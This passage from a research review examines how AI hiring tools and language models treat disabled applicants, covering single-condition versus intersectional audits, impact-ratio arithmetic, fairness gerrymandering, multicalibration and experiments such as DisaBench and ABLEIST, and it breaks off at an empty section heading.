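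In *Who Gets Left Behind?*, Dash, Bangera and colleagues (2025) used the same nine categories to check which groups language models mention in general advice about accessibility. The models often mentioned vision, hearing and mobility, but rarely speech. The researchers scored each category separately, so an answer could get credit for both hearing and vision without offering anything that works for someone who is deaf and blind.

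In *AccessEval*, the researchers themselves decided what counted as a worse answer. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a Microsoft project, gave disabled people a say in that decision. In five online workshops, more than 100 disabled people described how AI models had failed them. Specialists in finding faults in AI systems looked for further failures and worked with disabled contributors to turn the results into twelve categories of harm, including stereotyping, pity and advice to hide a disability. The disabled contributors could veto any category they did not recognise as a real harm.

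Workshop participants noticed that models could give discriminatory reasoning when a question was asked from an employer's point of view, but avoided it when a disabled person asked for herself. Two automated filters for offensive content caught only 1% and 2% of the answers that human raters judged harmful. The team recruited participants through a network for disabled employees, so it probably heard less from people whom hiring systems had kept out of work.

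Each of the 175 prompts in *DisaBench* targets one kind of harm, one area of life and one of five areas of disability. The team gave the prompts to three models, and two raters from a panel of four judged each of the 525 answers. All four had personal experience of disability. A fifth person settled the 143 cases in which the two raters disagreed. In the final ratings, 37.3% of the answers about vision counted as harmful, compared with 30.0% for hearing and speech and 17.5% for neurodiversity and learning.

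The team wrote only 26 of the 175 prompts by changing the disability in an otherwise identical question, so differences between groups may partly reflect the questions rather than how badly the models treat each group. For example, a question about how a blind person can cook an egg invites dangerous advice in a way that a question about dyslexia may not. However, the gap between vision and neurodiversity held for each model, and harm involving vision appeared in nine of the ten applicable categories, so one unusual group of questions is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Kim and colleagues describe several findings as only directional because the numbers are small, and they leave prompts about intersectional groups to future work.

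### Why researchers vary one condition at a time

The table shows what the main tests varied and which combinations they left out.

| Test | What varied | Combinations left out |
|---|---|---|
| Ameri and colleagues | Spinal cord injury, Asperger's syndrome or neither; level of experience | Both conditions together; women with either condition |
| Glazko and colleagues | One of five conditions, or "disability" in general | Any two conditions; the same condition with another sex, race or age |
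| Kamruzzaman and Kim | "Yes", "no" or no answer; in separate tests, sex or race | Any named conditions, alone or together; disabled candidates against non-disabled ones of another sex or race |
| Panda and colleagues | One of nine categories of disability | Any two categories; disability with sex or race |
| Kim and colleagues | One of five areas of disability | Any two areas; planned combinations with sex, race or age |

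Some experiments, including *ABLEIST* and a study of 29 models by Wang, Shen and Thaler, combine disability with other characteristics. But there are good reasons to begin with one condition.

Single-condition tests vary one condition at a time mainly so that the cause of any difference is clear. If one application mentions autism and depression and the other mentions neither, the researcher cannot tell whether autism, depression or the combination caused the difference. To separate these effects, she needs four versions of the application: one with neither condition, one with only autism, one with only depression, and one with both.

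Glazko and colleagues used four CV items to signal each condition, so a CV for two conditions would have eight. If GPT-4 ranked that CV lower, the reason might be the combination of conditions, or it might be that GPT-4 marked candidates down for every additional item about disability.

Sample size is also a constraint, especially in tests of human employers. The 6,016 applications that Ameri and colleagues sent produced only about 330 expressions of interest. If they had divided the same number of applications among four groups, including one with both conditions, the margin of error on the interaction would have been about 2.2 percentage points either way, which is larger than the effect of either condition. They could have detected only an extreme interaction, and their estimates for the single conditions would have been less precise.

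This argument is much weaker for software. Five conditions make ten pairs, so testing every pair ten times would have added 100 rankings to the GPT-4 experiment. That was a fair amount of work in 2023, when the researchers had to use the ChatGPT website because the programming interface did not let them upload documents for comparison. Kamruzzaman and Kim collected a thousand times that many samples for one experiment. A researcher testing a language model today may still have trouble writing convincing combined profiles, but she has the means to test them.

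Testing conditions separately also shows which of them a fix has helped. The instructions that Glazko and colleagues gave their customised version raised the number of first places for deafness from one to nine, but left the number for depression unchanged. If they had tested only a general "disability" CV, they would have seen ten first places out of ten and could have concluded that the problem was solved.

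### What differences between conditions imply about combinations

Differences in results between conditions are a good reason to test more conditions, but they do not show how a hiring system treats a person who has two.

The customised version of GPT-4 ranked the deafness CV first in nine of ten trials and the depression CV first in two. If the model reacts only to the condition it treats worse, a CV for a deaf applicant with depression should come first about twice in ten trials. If the losses add up, it should come first about once, because the deafness CV lost one first place and the depression CV lost eight. The combined CV could also do better than either prediction, for instance if a second disability award made the candidate look more accomplished. Ten trials are too few to distinguish the first two possibilities, and the single-condition results do not rule out the third.

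Counting how often a CV comes first can hide the effect of a second condition. With the original GPT-4, the autism CV never came first. An auditor who found that a CV mentioning both autism and depression also never came first might conclude that depression did no further harm, even though the test could not have detected any. Scoring each CV numerically would help, as would using a control CV weak enough that the autism CV sometimes beats it.

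Similar results for two conditions tested separately don't show how employers would treat a candidate with both. Ameri and colleagues took the similar results for spinal cord injury and Asperger's syndrome as a sign that employers are reluctant to hire disabled people in general. If so, a second condition might change little, and about 4.9% of employers would show interest in candidates with both. If each condition instead reduces interest separately, the figure would be about 3.2%.

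## Why passing every single-condition test does not settle the combined case

A hiring system can pass a separate test for each condition and still reject most applicants who have several. Small disadvantages can add up to cross a threshold that none of them crosses alone. The average for a larger group can hide bad treatment of a minority within it. The system may also respond to a combination of conditions in a way that nobody could predict from its response to each one alone.

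### Small disadvantages that accumulate

Suppose a CV screen passes 50% of applicants who have no condition. Hearing loss, depression and chronic pain each multiply an applicant's chance of passing by 0.9, so 45% of applicants with only one of them pass. The impact ratio is 0.9 for each condition, and the screen passes all three single-condition tests under the four-fifths rule. Applicants with two of the conditions have a ratio of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold. For applicants with all three, the ratio is 0.9³ = 0.73, and the screen fails.

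The conditions do not interact on the ratio scale here, since multiplying their separate effects gives exactly the combined effect. The mistake is to apply the threshold to each condition separately. To keep applicants with all three conditions above 0.8, each condition alone would need a ratio of at least 0.93.

An auditor could do this calculation without new test cases if she knew that the ratios multiply, but she can only find out whether they do by testing at least some combined profiles.

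### A subgroup that disappears into an average

Outcome audits can also dilute a disparity that affects only part of a group. Suppose 1,000 blind people apply for jobs, and 100 of them have a second condition. The system selects 180 of the other 900, or 20%, the same rate as for applicants who aren't blind. It selects only five of the 100, or 5%. The selection rate for all blind applicants is therefore 18.5%. Their impact ratio is 0.925, which looks acceptable, but the ratio for the 100 with a second condition is 0.25.

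Even if the system had rejected all 100, the ratio for blind applicants would have been 0.90. In general, if a subgroup makes up a share *s* of its group and has an impact ratio of *r*, and the rest of the group does as well as the comparison group, the ratio for the whole group is

1 − *s*(1 − *r*).

A subgroup that makes up less than a fifth of its group can therefore never bring the group's ratio below 0.8, even if the system rejects every member of the subgroup. The test can also miss poor treatment of larger subgroups. If 22% of disabled applicants have several conditions, the low estimate above, a system could select those applicants at a tenth of the normal rate and disabled applicants as a whole would still pass. If the share is 48%, the high estimate, the group would still pass with those applicants selected at six-tenths of the normal rate.

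### Rules that react to a combination

In the earlier video interview example, captions and spoken questions each solved the problem for one condition but could fail people who were deaf and had low vision. In an outcome audit, those failures would slightly lower the averages for both conditions. Sometimes the averages do not reveal a combined group's failures at all. The table shows invented results for 1,000 applicants, half of them women, with the same share of disabled people in each sex.

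| Group | Applicants | Passed | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled women | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Disabled men | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Non-disabled women | 450 | 240 | 53% |
| Non-disabled men | 450 | 210 | 47% |

The selection rate is exactly 50% for women, men, disabled applicants and non-disabled applicants. Separate audits of sex and disability would therefore find no disparity, although disabled women pass a quarter as often as disabled men. Such an exact balance would be a coincidence in real data, but an approximate balance is enough to pass under the four-fifths rule.

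### Why "additive" depends on the scale

Statisticians often test for interaction with a logistic model, which uses odds instead of probabilities. The odds are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing, so a 20% chance gives odds of 0.25. For two conditions, A and B, the model is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁A + *b*₂B + *b*₃AB

*p* is the probability of passing. A equals 1 for applicants with condition A and 0 for everyone else, and B works the same way for condition B. The coefficient *b*₀ sets the rate for people with neither condition, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the separate effects of A and B. The product AB equals 1 only for people with both conditions, so *b*₃ is the interaction.

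Suppose a system passes 20% of applicants with neither condition, 10% of those with only condition A, 10% of those with only condition B, and 3% of those with both. The auditor's method of combining the two separate effects determines whether 3% is better or worse than expected.

| Scale | Predicted rate for both conditions | How the actual 3% compares |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 0% | Better, by 3 points |
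| Ratios | 5% | Worse, at 0.6 times the prediction |
| Log odds | 4.7% | Worse, with *b*₃ = −0.47 |

An auditor who subtracts percentage points would report that having both conditions does less harm than the sum of their separate harms, while one who fits the logistic model would report that the conditions compound each other. Both calculations would be correct, so a claim of compounding means little without the scale used.

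According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, if two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both. Epidemiologists have argued for years about which scale to prefer, and *Bayesian estimation of the measurement of interactions in epidemiological studies* cites several who favour the additive one. In hiring, percentage points show how many people lose a place, ratios match the four-fifths rule, and log odds may better describe a scoring model that adds up weighted features before it produces a probability. An auditor can avoid the choice by publishing all four rates. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide for medical researchers, describes a similar layout that lets readers judge different types of interaction.

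Common measures of intersectional fairness don't separate interaction from accumulation. *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness* (Kanubala and Valera, 2025) simulated loan decisions with known biases, some from race and sex separately and some only from their combination. All four measures tested rose as either type of bias grew stronger, so a high value could come from either. However, the simulation defines interaction on the probability scale but creates it inside a non-linear formula, where setting the interaction coefficient to zero does not guarantee zero interaction in probabilities.

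### Fairness gerrymandering

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "fairness gerrymandering" for systems that look fair on each characteristic but treat some combination badly. In its example, the population is split equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and a system passes only Black men and white women. The pass rate is 50% for Black people, white people, men and women, but no Black woman passes.

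They call a system fair if every group in a chosen collection satisfies

(group's share of the population) × (gap between its selection rate and the overall rate) ≤ γ,

where γ is a limit that the auditor sets. In the table of 1,000 applicants, disabled women make up 5% of the pool and their rate is 30 points below the average, so their unfairness score is 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015. A limit of 0.01 would catch this, but a limit of 0.02 would not.

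Kearns and colleagues treat the audit as a prediction problem to avoid checking every combination. The auditor gives a learning program only each applicant's protected characteristics and the system's decision. The program searches for a simple rule that predicts the decisions from those characteristics. If it finds one that predicts better than always guessing the more common decision, the rule identifies a group whose selection rate differs from the average. The auditor can then calculate that group's unfairness score.

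They also proved the converse. A fast audit that always found such groups could solve a learning problem that computer scientists believe has no fast general solution: finding a rule slightly better than chance when no rule is perfect. This holds even for groups as simple as "deaf, female and over 50". Ordinary learning methods often work well in practice, but a search that finds nothing does not prove that no group is treated unfairly.

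Disability audits are probably limited more by the number of applicants than by computing time. Ne'eman's 36 diagnostic categories have about 69 billion possible combinations, but only 630 pairs and 7,140 sets of three. A computer can check each of these pairs and sets, but finding enough applicants in each is much harder.

The researchers also built a training method in which one program proposes a model and another looks for the group that the model treats most unfairly. The first program then adjusts the model, and the cycle repeats. They tested the method by predicting which of 1,994 American communities had high rates of violent crime, with 18 protected features related to race. Predicting low crime everywhere would have been wrong about 30% of the time. Their models ranged from 12% error with an unfairness score of 0.025 to 21% error with no measured unfairness.

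Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, extended the test to four datasets. Models they trained to be fair on each characteristic separately often still treated combinations unfairly, so gerrymandering can arise without anyone intending it. However, they measured fairness on the same records they had used for training, and disability was not a protected characteristic in any of the datasets. In hiring, *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) similarly reports that one language model's lowest impact ratio was 0.81 across races but 0.62 across intersectional groups, although the paper favours a competing product.

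The definition is weak because it multiplies the gap by the group's size. As Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, a group smaller than γ has essentially no protection. If γ is 0.01, a system could reject every member of a group that makes up 0.5% of applicants and still count as fair. The formula also discourages auditors from collecting data. If a group's share of the records rises from 1% to 2%, its unfairness score doubles even though the system treats its members no worse.

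Kearns and colleagues included the weighting because estimates for very small groups are unreliable, but it leaves people with rare combinations of conditions almost unprotected. Auditors should also keep the single-characteristic tests, because *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) shows that a system can treat most subgroups fairly and still be unfair to a whole group when some of its subgroups are sparse.

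### Accurate predictions for many groups at once

Some hiring systems predict how likely an applicant is to do well in a job. An auditor can check whether these predictions are accurate for each group instead of whether selection rates are equal. A system is calibrated for a group if, among members given a 70% chance of success, about 70% succeed.

A system can be calibrated for a whole group and still be unfair to people within it. If 40% of deaf applicants would do well, a system that scored every deaf applicant at 40% would be perfectly calibrated for them. An employer who interviewed only people with scores above 50% would reject them all, including the 40% who would do well.

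*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group in a large collection of overlapping groups. The collection can include any group above a minimum size that a simple calculation can identify, such as people who share four characteristics. The method repeatedly finds a group and a score level at which the average prediction is wrong and corrects those predictions, until the remaining errors are small.

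They proved that this barely reduces accuracy, although the search can be as hard as searching for gerrymandered groups. The number of records that guarantees success grows slowly with the number of groups but faster as the minimum group size shrinks. In their formula, halving the minimum size multiplies that number by about 2.8.

Multicalibration treats the recorded results as the truth, as Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge. If disabled employees received poor appraisals because their employer refused them accommodations, accurate predictions of those appraisals would repeat that unfairness. Employers also see job performance only for people they hire, so they may have no results for a combination they have always rejected.

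### What single-characteristic results can bound

Testing every combination may be impractical, but single-characteristic results alone often don't limit how low the selection rate for a combination could be. The 18.5% selection rate for blind applicants in the earlier example is compatible with any rate from 0% to 100% for the tenth of them who have a second condition.

Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, identify what further information would help settle the combined case. They measure the gap between two groups as the logarithm of the ratio of their rates, so gaps can be added where ratios would be multiplied. If the characteristics are independent of each other, both among all applicants and among those with each result, the largest gaps for each characteristic add up to the largest combined gap.

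Molina and Loiseau say that real data almost never meet these conditions. For a system that only passes or rejects people, they can all hold only if at most one characteristic affects the result. Multiplying selection ratios, as in 0.9³, is justified if the characteristics are unrelated both among all applicants and among those who pass. But even that is doubtful for disability, because disabilities often occur together, as autism and mental health conditions do in the British survey.

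For the general case, they proved a looser bound. In at least a share 1 − δ of random comparisons between applicants' groups, the gap is no larger than

(sum of the largest single-characteristic gaps) + 2√2 × *s*\* / √δ,

where *s*\* is zero if the characteristics meet the conditions above and grows as they depart from them. To cover 90% of comparisons, the auditor must multiply *s*\* by about 8.9. With an *s*\* of only 0.05, the bound would allow an impact ratio as low as 0.64 even if every single-characteristic test had found perfect equality.

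Calculating *s*\* also requires records of which characteristics each applicant has together, and separate tests of blindness, autism and depression do not provide these. But *s*\* is easier to estimate than the combined gaps because the records do not need to include many people with every combination.

The paper's more practical idea is to group related characteristics. An auditor could treat autism and anxiety as one characteristic with four values (neither, either alone, or both) and keep hearing loss separate. Molina and Loiseau wrote a program that keeps merging characteristics as long as each combined category has enough people. In tests on US census data with eight characteristics at a time, merging improved their estimates of the worst combined gap. They concede that the bounds themselves were "not very effective".

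A guarantee for 90% of comparisons also does not cover the other 10%, which could include everyone with a rare combination. Molina and Loiseau argue that protecting every tiny group may reduce accuracy too much and that a company might compensate the few people affected directly. In hiring, the employer would have to know who those people were, and it could not learn this from an audit that leaves them out.

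### Whether groups can be divided without end

Every group that an auditor defines contains smaller ones. *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (Kong, 2022) describes the dilemma this creates. If auditors keep dividing groups, they end up with individuals, and 30 yes-or-no characteristics already produce more than a billion groups. If they stop earlier, they exclude somebody, which Kong regards as a new form of gerrymandering.

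Her hiring example shows why the stopping point is hard to choose. Suppose a company's records show better outcomes for Asian men with work visas and degrees from East Coast universities than for Asian men with US citizenship and degrees from West Coast universities. The difference could reflect discrimination or chance, and the records alone are not enough to determine whether the second group needs protection.

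Kearns and colleagues accept that some limit is necessary, because any imperfect system is unfair to the "group" of people it misjudges. They therefore consider only large groups with fairly simple definitions. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, a 2026 paper on intersectional audits, makes the related statistical point that as groups shrink, the uncertainty in each estimate eventually exceeds the gap the auditor wants to measure.

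Kong replies that a minimum group size excludes people who are rare in the data because of discrimination. She is right, but auditors can also choose groups for reasons other than size. These reasons are open to dispute but not arbitrary. For example, an auditor can test how a system treats people who are both deaf and blind because the usual accommodations for deafness rely on sight and those for blindness rely on hearing. An auditor can also test the combination of depression and back pain because it is common.

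The shortage of data mainly affects outcome audits, since an auditor who runs paired tests can invent applicants with rare combinations. She still can't test every combination, so she should publish a list of those she left out.

### What subgroup statistics leave out

Kong's more basic objection is that comparing ever finer groups misses what intersectionality is about, which is how forms of oppression such as racism, sexism and ableism work together. Her example is airport scanners that require the operator to choose "male" or "female". An auditor cannot compare false alarms for nonbinary travellers if the system has no category for them. The yes-or-no disability form for US federal contractors similarly had no category for people with several conditions.

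She also argues that equal rates can be unfair. If a philosophy department admits a third of its 30 white male applicants and a third of its three Black female applicants, it takes ten white men and one Black woman, and the imbalance in the profession continues. Equal rates among disabled subgroups can also be misleading, since a badly designed test could reject all of them at the same high rate.

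These are strong arguments against treating equal subgroup rates as proof of fairness, but weaker arguments against measuring the rates at all. In Crenshaw's General Motors example, counting Black women separately could not show how racism and sexism had worked together at the company, but it did show an exclusion that was not visible in the total for women.

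## What experiments on combined identities have found

The two largest experiments that combine disability with other identities in AI hiring seem to contradict each other. In *ABLEIST*, Phutane and colleagues concluded that harms to disabled candidates who are also women, transgender or Dalit are "not simply additive but compounded". In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) found that the effects of disability, sex and race on language models' choices are additive. The teams measured different things, and testing for an interaction between disability and sex requires both disabled and non-disabled candidates of each sex, which only Wang's team included.

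### How language models talk about disabled candidates

Phutane and colleagues told six models to act as a recruiting tool and present their reasoning as a conversation between two hiring managers. The candidate was 35, had a unisex name and five years of experience, and wanted a job as a school teacher or software developer. The profile also listed the identities under study, such as blind, woman and Dalit. With 47 profiles, two jobs, six models and five repetitions, the experiment produced 2,820 conversations, or 60 per profile.

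The researchers looked for eight kinds of harmful framing. Five are specific to disability:

- treating everyone with the same condition as alike
- portraying the candidate as less capable or independent (infantilization)
- presenting technology as a fix for the disability (technoableism)
- worrying about how parents or clients will react (anticipated ableism)
- offering help that the candidate has not asked for (ability saviorism)

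The other three, which can apply to any marginalized identity, are "inspiration porn" (praising the candidate as inspiring because of the identity), superhumanization (crediting the identity with extraordinary abilities), and tokenism (valuing the candidate mainly as a gain for diversity).

Four experts with disabilities helped refine these definitions. The researchers then labelled 165 conversations by hand and had a version of GPT-5 label the rest. On 60 hand-labelled conversations set aside as a check, GPT-5's labels matched the human labels between 78% and 90% of the time, depending on the harm.

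At least one harm appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates, compared with 43.3% of those about the baseline candidate. The baseline figure is high partly because that profile listed the candidate's disability as "none", and some models generated comments that this would save the employer the cost of accommodations. Such comments could count as harms.

The 99.7% comes from a strict test, which counts a conversation if any of the eight harms appears in it, even by implication. One example of technoableism is GPT-4.1's line "with the right tools, they can be just as productive as anyone else", which a real manager might say in the candidate's favour. The prompt also asked for an elaborate discussion of a candidate but gave little information besides identity. The result shows how readily models produce these framings when identity is prominent. They might do so less often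 with a full CV to discuss.

### What changed when gender and caste were added

The three general harms rose by between 10% and 51% when the disabled candidate also had a marginalized gender and caste, compared with 6% when the candidate had dominant identities such as man and Brahmin. The table shows the changes for marginalized identities, relative to candidates with only a disability.

| Harm | Woman or transgender | Dalit | Both |
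|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenism | +24% | +42% | +51% |
| Inspiration porn | +4% | −3% | +51% |
| Superhumanization | +8% | +20% | +10% |

Only tokenism rose steadily. Inspiration porn hardly changed until the profile combined gender and caste. Superhumanization rose less when the profile included both than when it included caste alone.

Some of the published percentages are also inconsistent. The paper reports that superhumanization rose by 37% when gender was added to disability and caste, but its other figures show a fall, from 20% above the disability-only level to 10% above it. The figures for tokenism have a similar problem. The researchers may have defined the groups differently for different comparisons, but the exact sizes of these increases are unreliable.

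Profiles that gave a caste also placed the job in India, while those that gave only a disability named no country, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of caste. Comparing disabled Dalit candidates with disabled Brahmin candidates avoids this problem, since both were applying in India. The Dalit candidates faced modestly more tokenism and inspiration porn. Disabled transgender candidates also faced more of both than disabled men did. This is fair evidence that a second marginalized identity changes how models talk about a disabled candidate.

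The five disability-specific harms did not generally increase. Phutane and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, because once a profile mentioned a disability, these harms appeared in nearly every conversation and could not become much more common. That is true of some models but not all. Infantilization appeared in 71% of conversations on average, but in only 34% of those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Although it could have risen, adding both gender and caste changed it by less than half a percent. Anticipated ableism fell by 8%.

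### The comparison that is missing

None of the 47 profiles gives a gender without a disability, so the experiment cannot show whether disability and gender interact.

Suppose tokenism appears in 60% of conversations about disabled men and 75% of those about disabled women. If the figures for non-disabled men and women are 5% and 20%, being a woman adds 15 points in both groups and there is no interaction. If both are 5%, being a woman matters only in combination with disability. *ABLEIST* compares men and women only among disabled people, so its results fit both possibilities equally well.

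The profiles cover all four combinations of disability status and caste, because two of them are of a non-disabled Brahmin and a non-disabled Dalit. Two others, of a non-disabled American and a non-disabled Indian, complete the combinations for nationality. But the published comparisons all start from the baseline candidate or from a disabled group, so they don't estimate these interactions either. The data could reveal only a strong interaction, because with 60 conversations for each non-disabled profile and 180 for each disabled caste group, the margin of error could be as large as 21 percentage points.

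An earlier experiment, reported in *Unpacking the Interdependent Systems of Discrimination* (Hassan, Huenerfauth and Alm, 2021), had BERT, an early language model from Google, predict missing words in sentences about people, and scored how positive or negative the words were. Mentioning a disability made them more negative. Adding race or gender to the disability made little further difference, and adding both made the words less negative, the opposite of compounding. But like the later experiment, this one did not test race or gender without disability, as the researchers acknowledge. BERT also differs greatly from the systems employers use now, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

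### Which candidates the models choose

Wang and colleagues had models choose between candidates. They used public data on 177 American occupations to generate 100 CVs for each occupation, with realistic education, experience and skills. They then made eight versions of every CV, one for each combination of man or woman, Black or white, and disabled or not, and stated these characteristics in a short block near the top.

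For each occupation, the researchers drew 400 random pairs of CVs with different qualifications and asked each model to pick one candidate from each pair, which gave 70,800 choices per model. Of the 29 models tested, 20 were instruction-tuned, meaning that their developers had trained them further to follow instructions and behave as people want.

Because the qualifications differed within each pair, the researchers used a logistic model to separate their effects from those of identity:

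log(chance of choosing candidate 1 / chance of choosing candidate 2) = sum of (weight × difference between the candidates)

Each qualification and each identity has its own weight. To test for interaction, the researchers added products such as female × disabled.

The instruction-tuned models chose disabled candidates 6% less often than otherwise identical non-disabled ones. They chose women 13% more often than men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones. In a meta-analysis, Lippens and colleagues found that human employers gave disabled candidates 41% fewer positive responses.

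None of the interactions between pairs of characteristics was statistically significant. The table shows what the published weights imply for each group. A value of 1.14 means the models would choose a candidate from that group 1.14 times as often as an otherwise identical non-disabled white man when the two compete directly.

| Group | Not disabled | Disabled | Effect of disability |
|---|---|---|---|
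| White men | 1.00 | 0.94 | −5.6% |
| White women | 1.14 | 1.07 | −6.2% |
| Black men | 1.10 | 1.02 | −6.6% |
| Black women | 1.23 | 1.14 | −7.3% |

The disability penalty is slightly larger for women and for Black candidates, but differences this small could easily be due to chance. The last row also relies on the assumption that disability, sex and race have no further effect when all three combine, because the published model includes only pairwise interactions.

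Effects that simply add up can still produce a noticeable gap. These weights imply that, in a direct choice between a disabled white man and an otherwise identical non-disabled Black woman, the models would pick the man about 43% of the time.

The experiment included over 1.4 million choices, enough to rule out large interactions. For women, the 95% confidence interval for the disability penalty runs from about 3% worse than the separate effects predict to about 2% milder. For Black candidates, it runs from about 4% worse to 1% milder. But the disability penalty is itself only about 6%, so an interaction half that size is still possible.

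These are also averages over 20 models, while an employer typically uses one. Some models favoured disabled candidates and others penalized them, so interactions could also be in opposite directions and cancel out in the average. Kamruzzaman and Kim found that racial preferences in Gemma and Llama shifted when profiles included disability, which is a reason to check each model individually.

Disability did interact with work experience. The penalty was about 7% for candidates with some experience and 11% for those with none. CVs without work experience also lacked the descriptions of skills that went with past jobs, so this missing information may explain the difference. Either way, the larger penalty could be important for people with several conditions, who are much less likely to be employed than people with a single condition.

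The experiment cannot show directly how models treat people with multiple disabilities. Every disabled candidate "reports a disability", with no condition named, so an applicant with one condition would look the same as an applicant with five. The label may also hide differences between conditions, since GPT-4 treated autism much worse than disability in general in the CV test by Glazko and colleagues.

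### What further training did to the disability penalty

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further on selected examples and feedback, a stage Wang and colleagues call alignment. To isolate its effect, they compared ten instruction-tuned models with unaligned versions of the same or closely related models.

The models chose disabled candidates 3.4% less often than non-disabled ones before the further training and 8.3% less often afterwards. The 8.3% gap is larger than the 6% above because only half of the instruction-tuned models have a matching earlier version. On the researchers' logarithmic scale, the penalty grew by 152%. The advantages for women and Black candidates grew by about 400%.

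The comparison is good evidence that the second stage of training changed the models' choices. It worsened the penalty in that disability affected more decisions, but disability mattered less relative to qualifications. The earlier versions barely responded to the CVs, and their choices were close to random. Further training increased the weights on education, experience, grades and skills by 235% to 352%, more than it increased the weight on disability. Before this training, being disabled reduced a candidate's chances as much as having 1.6 fewer years of education. Afterwards, the effect was equivalent to 0.9 fewer years.

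The advantages for women and Black candidates grew faster than the weights on qualifications, so disabled candidates were still treated differently from these groups. To find out why, the researchers examined 110,295 safety-related training examples for Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. Disability appeared in 4.6% of them, race in 5.1% and gender in 5.8%. The gap was wider for examples that argued for a group's equal standing, which were 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race.

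That is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is a correlation across three characteristics. A direct test would be to train the same model with more examples about disability and see whether the penalty shrinks.

### How both results can be true

Phutane and colleagues found more tokenism when a disabled candidate was also a woman or transgender. The weights published by Wang and colleagues imply that models choose disabled women more often than equally qualified disabled men. Both results would fit a model that treats being a woman as a gain for diversity, since it may bring this up in conversation and also count it in the candidate's favour.

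More tokenism or superhumanization is therefore not evidence of a lower chance of selection. Gemini's suggestion that an autistic developer might write "bug-free code" is a stereotype, but it might help him get the job. These framings can still do harm, for example if a recruiter reads them in a generated summary and expects the new employee to live up to them.

The prompt in *ABLEIST* asked for each conversation to end with the probability that the candidate would succeed. The paper analyses the conversations but not these probabilities, so it doesn't show whether candidates who faced more harmful framing were also given lower probabilities.

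The experiments also differed in which identities they covered. Wang and colleagues did not include caste or transgender candidates, so their result does not rule out an interaction between disability and either of these. For disability combined with sex or race, their experiment provides much stronger evidence about selection, because they measured choices and included every combination.

### Experiments on human employers

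Most field experiments on human employers have found little interaction between disability and sex on average. For *Disability, Gender and Hiring Discrimination*, Bjørnshagen, Rooth and Ugreninov (2023) sent 2,048 applications to 1,024 job openings in Stockholm, Gothenburg and Malmö. Each employer received two applications from candidates of the same sex, with disability assigned at random. Candidates with a disability said in the cover letter that they used a wheelchair because of a spinal cord injury and that this would not limit their work.

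Employers invited 19.9% of the non-disabled candidates to an interview and 15.0% of the wheelchair users. The penalty was 5.0 percentage points for men and 4.7 for women, so the estimated interaction between disability and gender was 0.3 points. But the margin of error on that estimate was about 4.3 points either way, almost as large as the penalty, so even an experiment of this size could have missed an interaction large enough to matter.

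The average also hid differences between occupations. In business sales, disclosing wheelchair use cut women's interview rate from 28.2% to 14.1%, while men's fell much less. In IT jobs, it cut men's rate by 7.8 percentage points and made no clear difference for women. If an audit pooled these occupations, the two patterns would partly cancel out.

These results are suggestive at best. The drop for women in sales amounts to roughly ten interviews instead of twenty, and the researchers looked at several occupations, which made it more likely that a large difference would appear in one of them by chance. They describe this part of the analysis as exploratory.

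Telephone interviews with employers give the IT result some support. One employer who had invited only the disabled woman said that female developers were so hard to find that a disability did not matter. Partway through the experiment, the researchers began sending IT employers a third application under a Middle Eastern name. Men with such names received far fewer invitations, but women did not. None of these candidates was disabled, so the experiment did not test disability together with ethnicity.

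Schwitter and colleagues found 13 experiments on how sex and disability combine in hiring, and only four reported a statistically significant interaction. In the Swedish experiment, one of the four, the interaction appeared only within occupations. In another, an American experiment on people with a history of cancer, an employment gap due to illness hurt women's chances more than men's. Such interactions depend on the job or the rest of the CV, so a test that averages over both could easily miss them.

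The review found only one experiment that combined disability with race, the accounting experiment by Ameri and colleagues. It used both Black- and white-sounding names and found no significant interaction between race and disability, but it was too small to detect an interaction unless the effect was large. The review found no experiment that combined disability with social class.

### Two conditions in one applicant

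There is far less evidence about people with more than one condition. No candidate in *ABLEIST* or the Swedish experiment has two.

Among 69 hiring experiments published between 1972 and January 2025, Schwitter and colleagues found one that combined conditions, a 1999 study by Stevenage and McKay of facial disfigurement and wheelchair use. Its participants knew they were taking part in research and rated invented applicants. Schwitter and colleagues count it among the studies in which visibly disabled candidates received lower ratings, but do not report how the applicant with both conditions fared.

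A search of the preprint server arXiv for papers since January 2025 found no experiment that gave one applicant more than one disability. The search returned the experiment by Kamruzzaman and Kim, but its candidates say only that they have a disability, without naming it. Such a test could exist in a journal or in a company's internal records, which the search did not cover.

The additive results for sex and race are a poor guide to how models would treat applicants with more than one disability. Most language models in these experiments favour women and Black candidates, so those identities partly offset the disability penalty. Two disabilities might each carry a penalty, and together they might suggest that the applicant will need a lot of support.

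*ABLEIST* comes close to the design needed to find out. It includes a candidate with no disability and candidates with each of three conditions, and lacks only candidates with two of those conditions. Testing the three possible pairs, at 60 conversations each, would have added 180 conversations to the existing 2,820.

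## How several conditions affect interviews, games and timed tests

A condition that an applicant leaves off her CV can still change how she speaks, clicks or reads in a recorded interview, a game or a timed test. An auditor has to know what an assessment measures before working out how two conditions combine to affect performance on it.

### What each assessment measures

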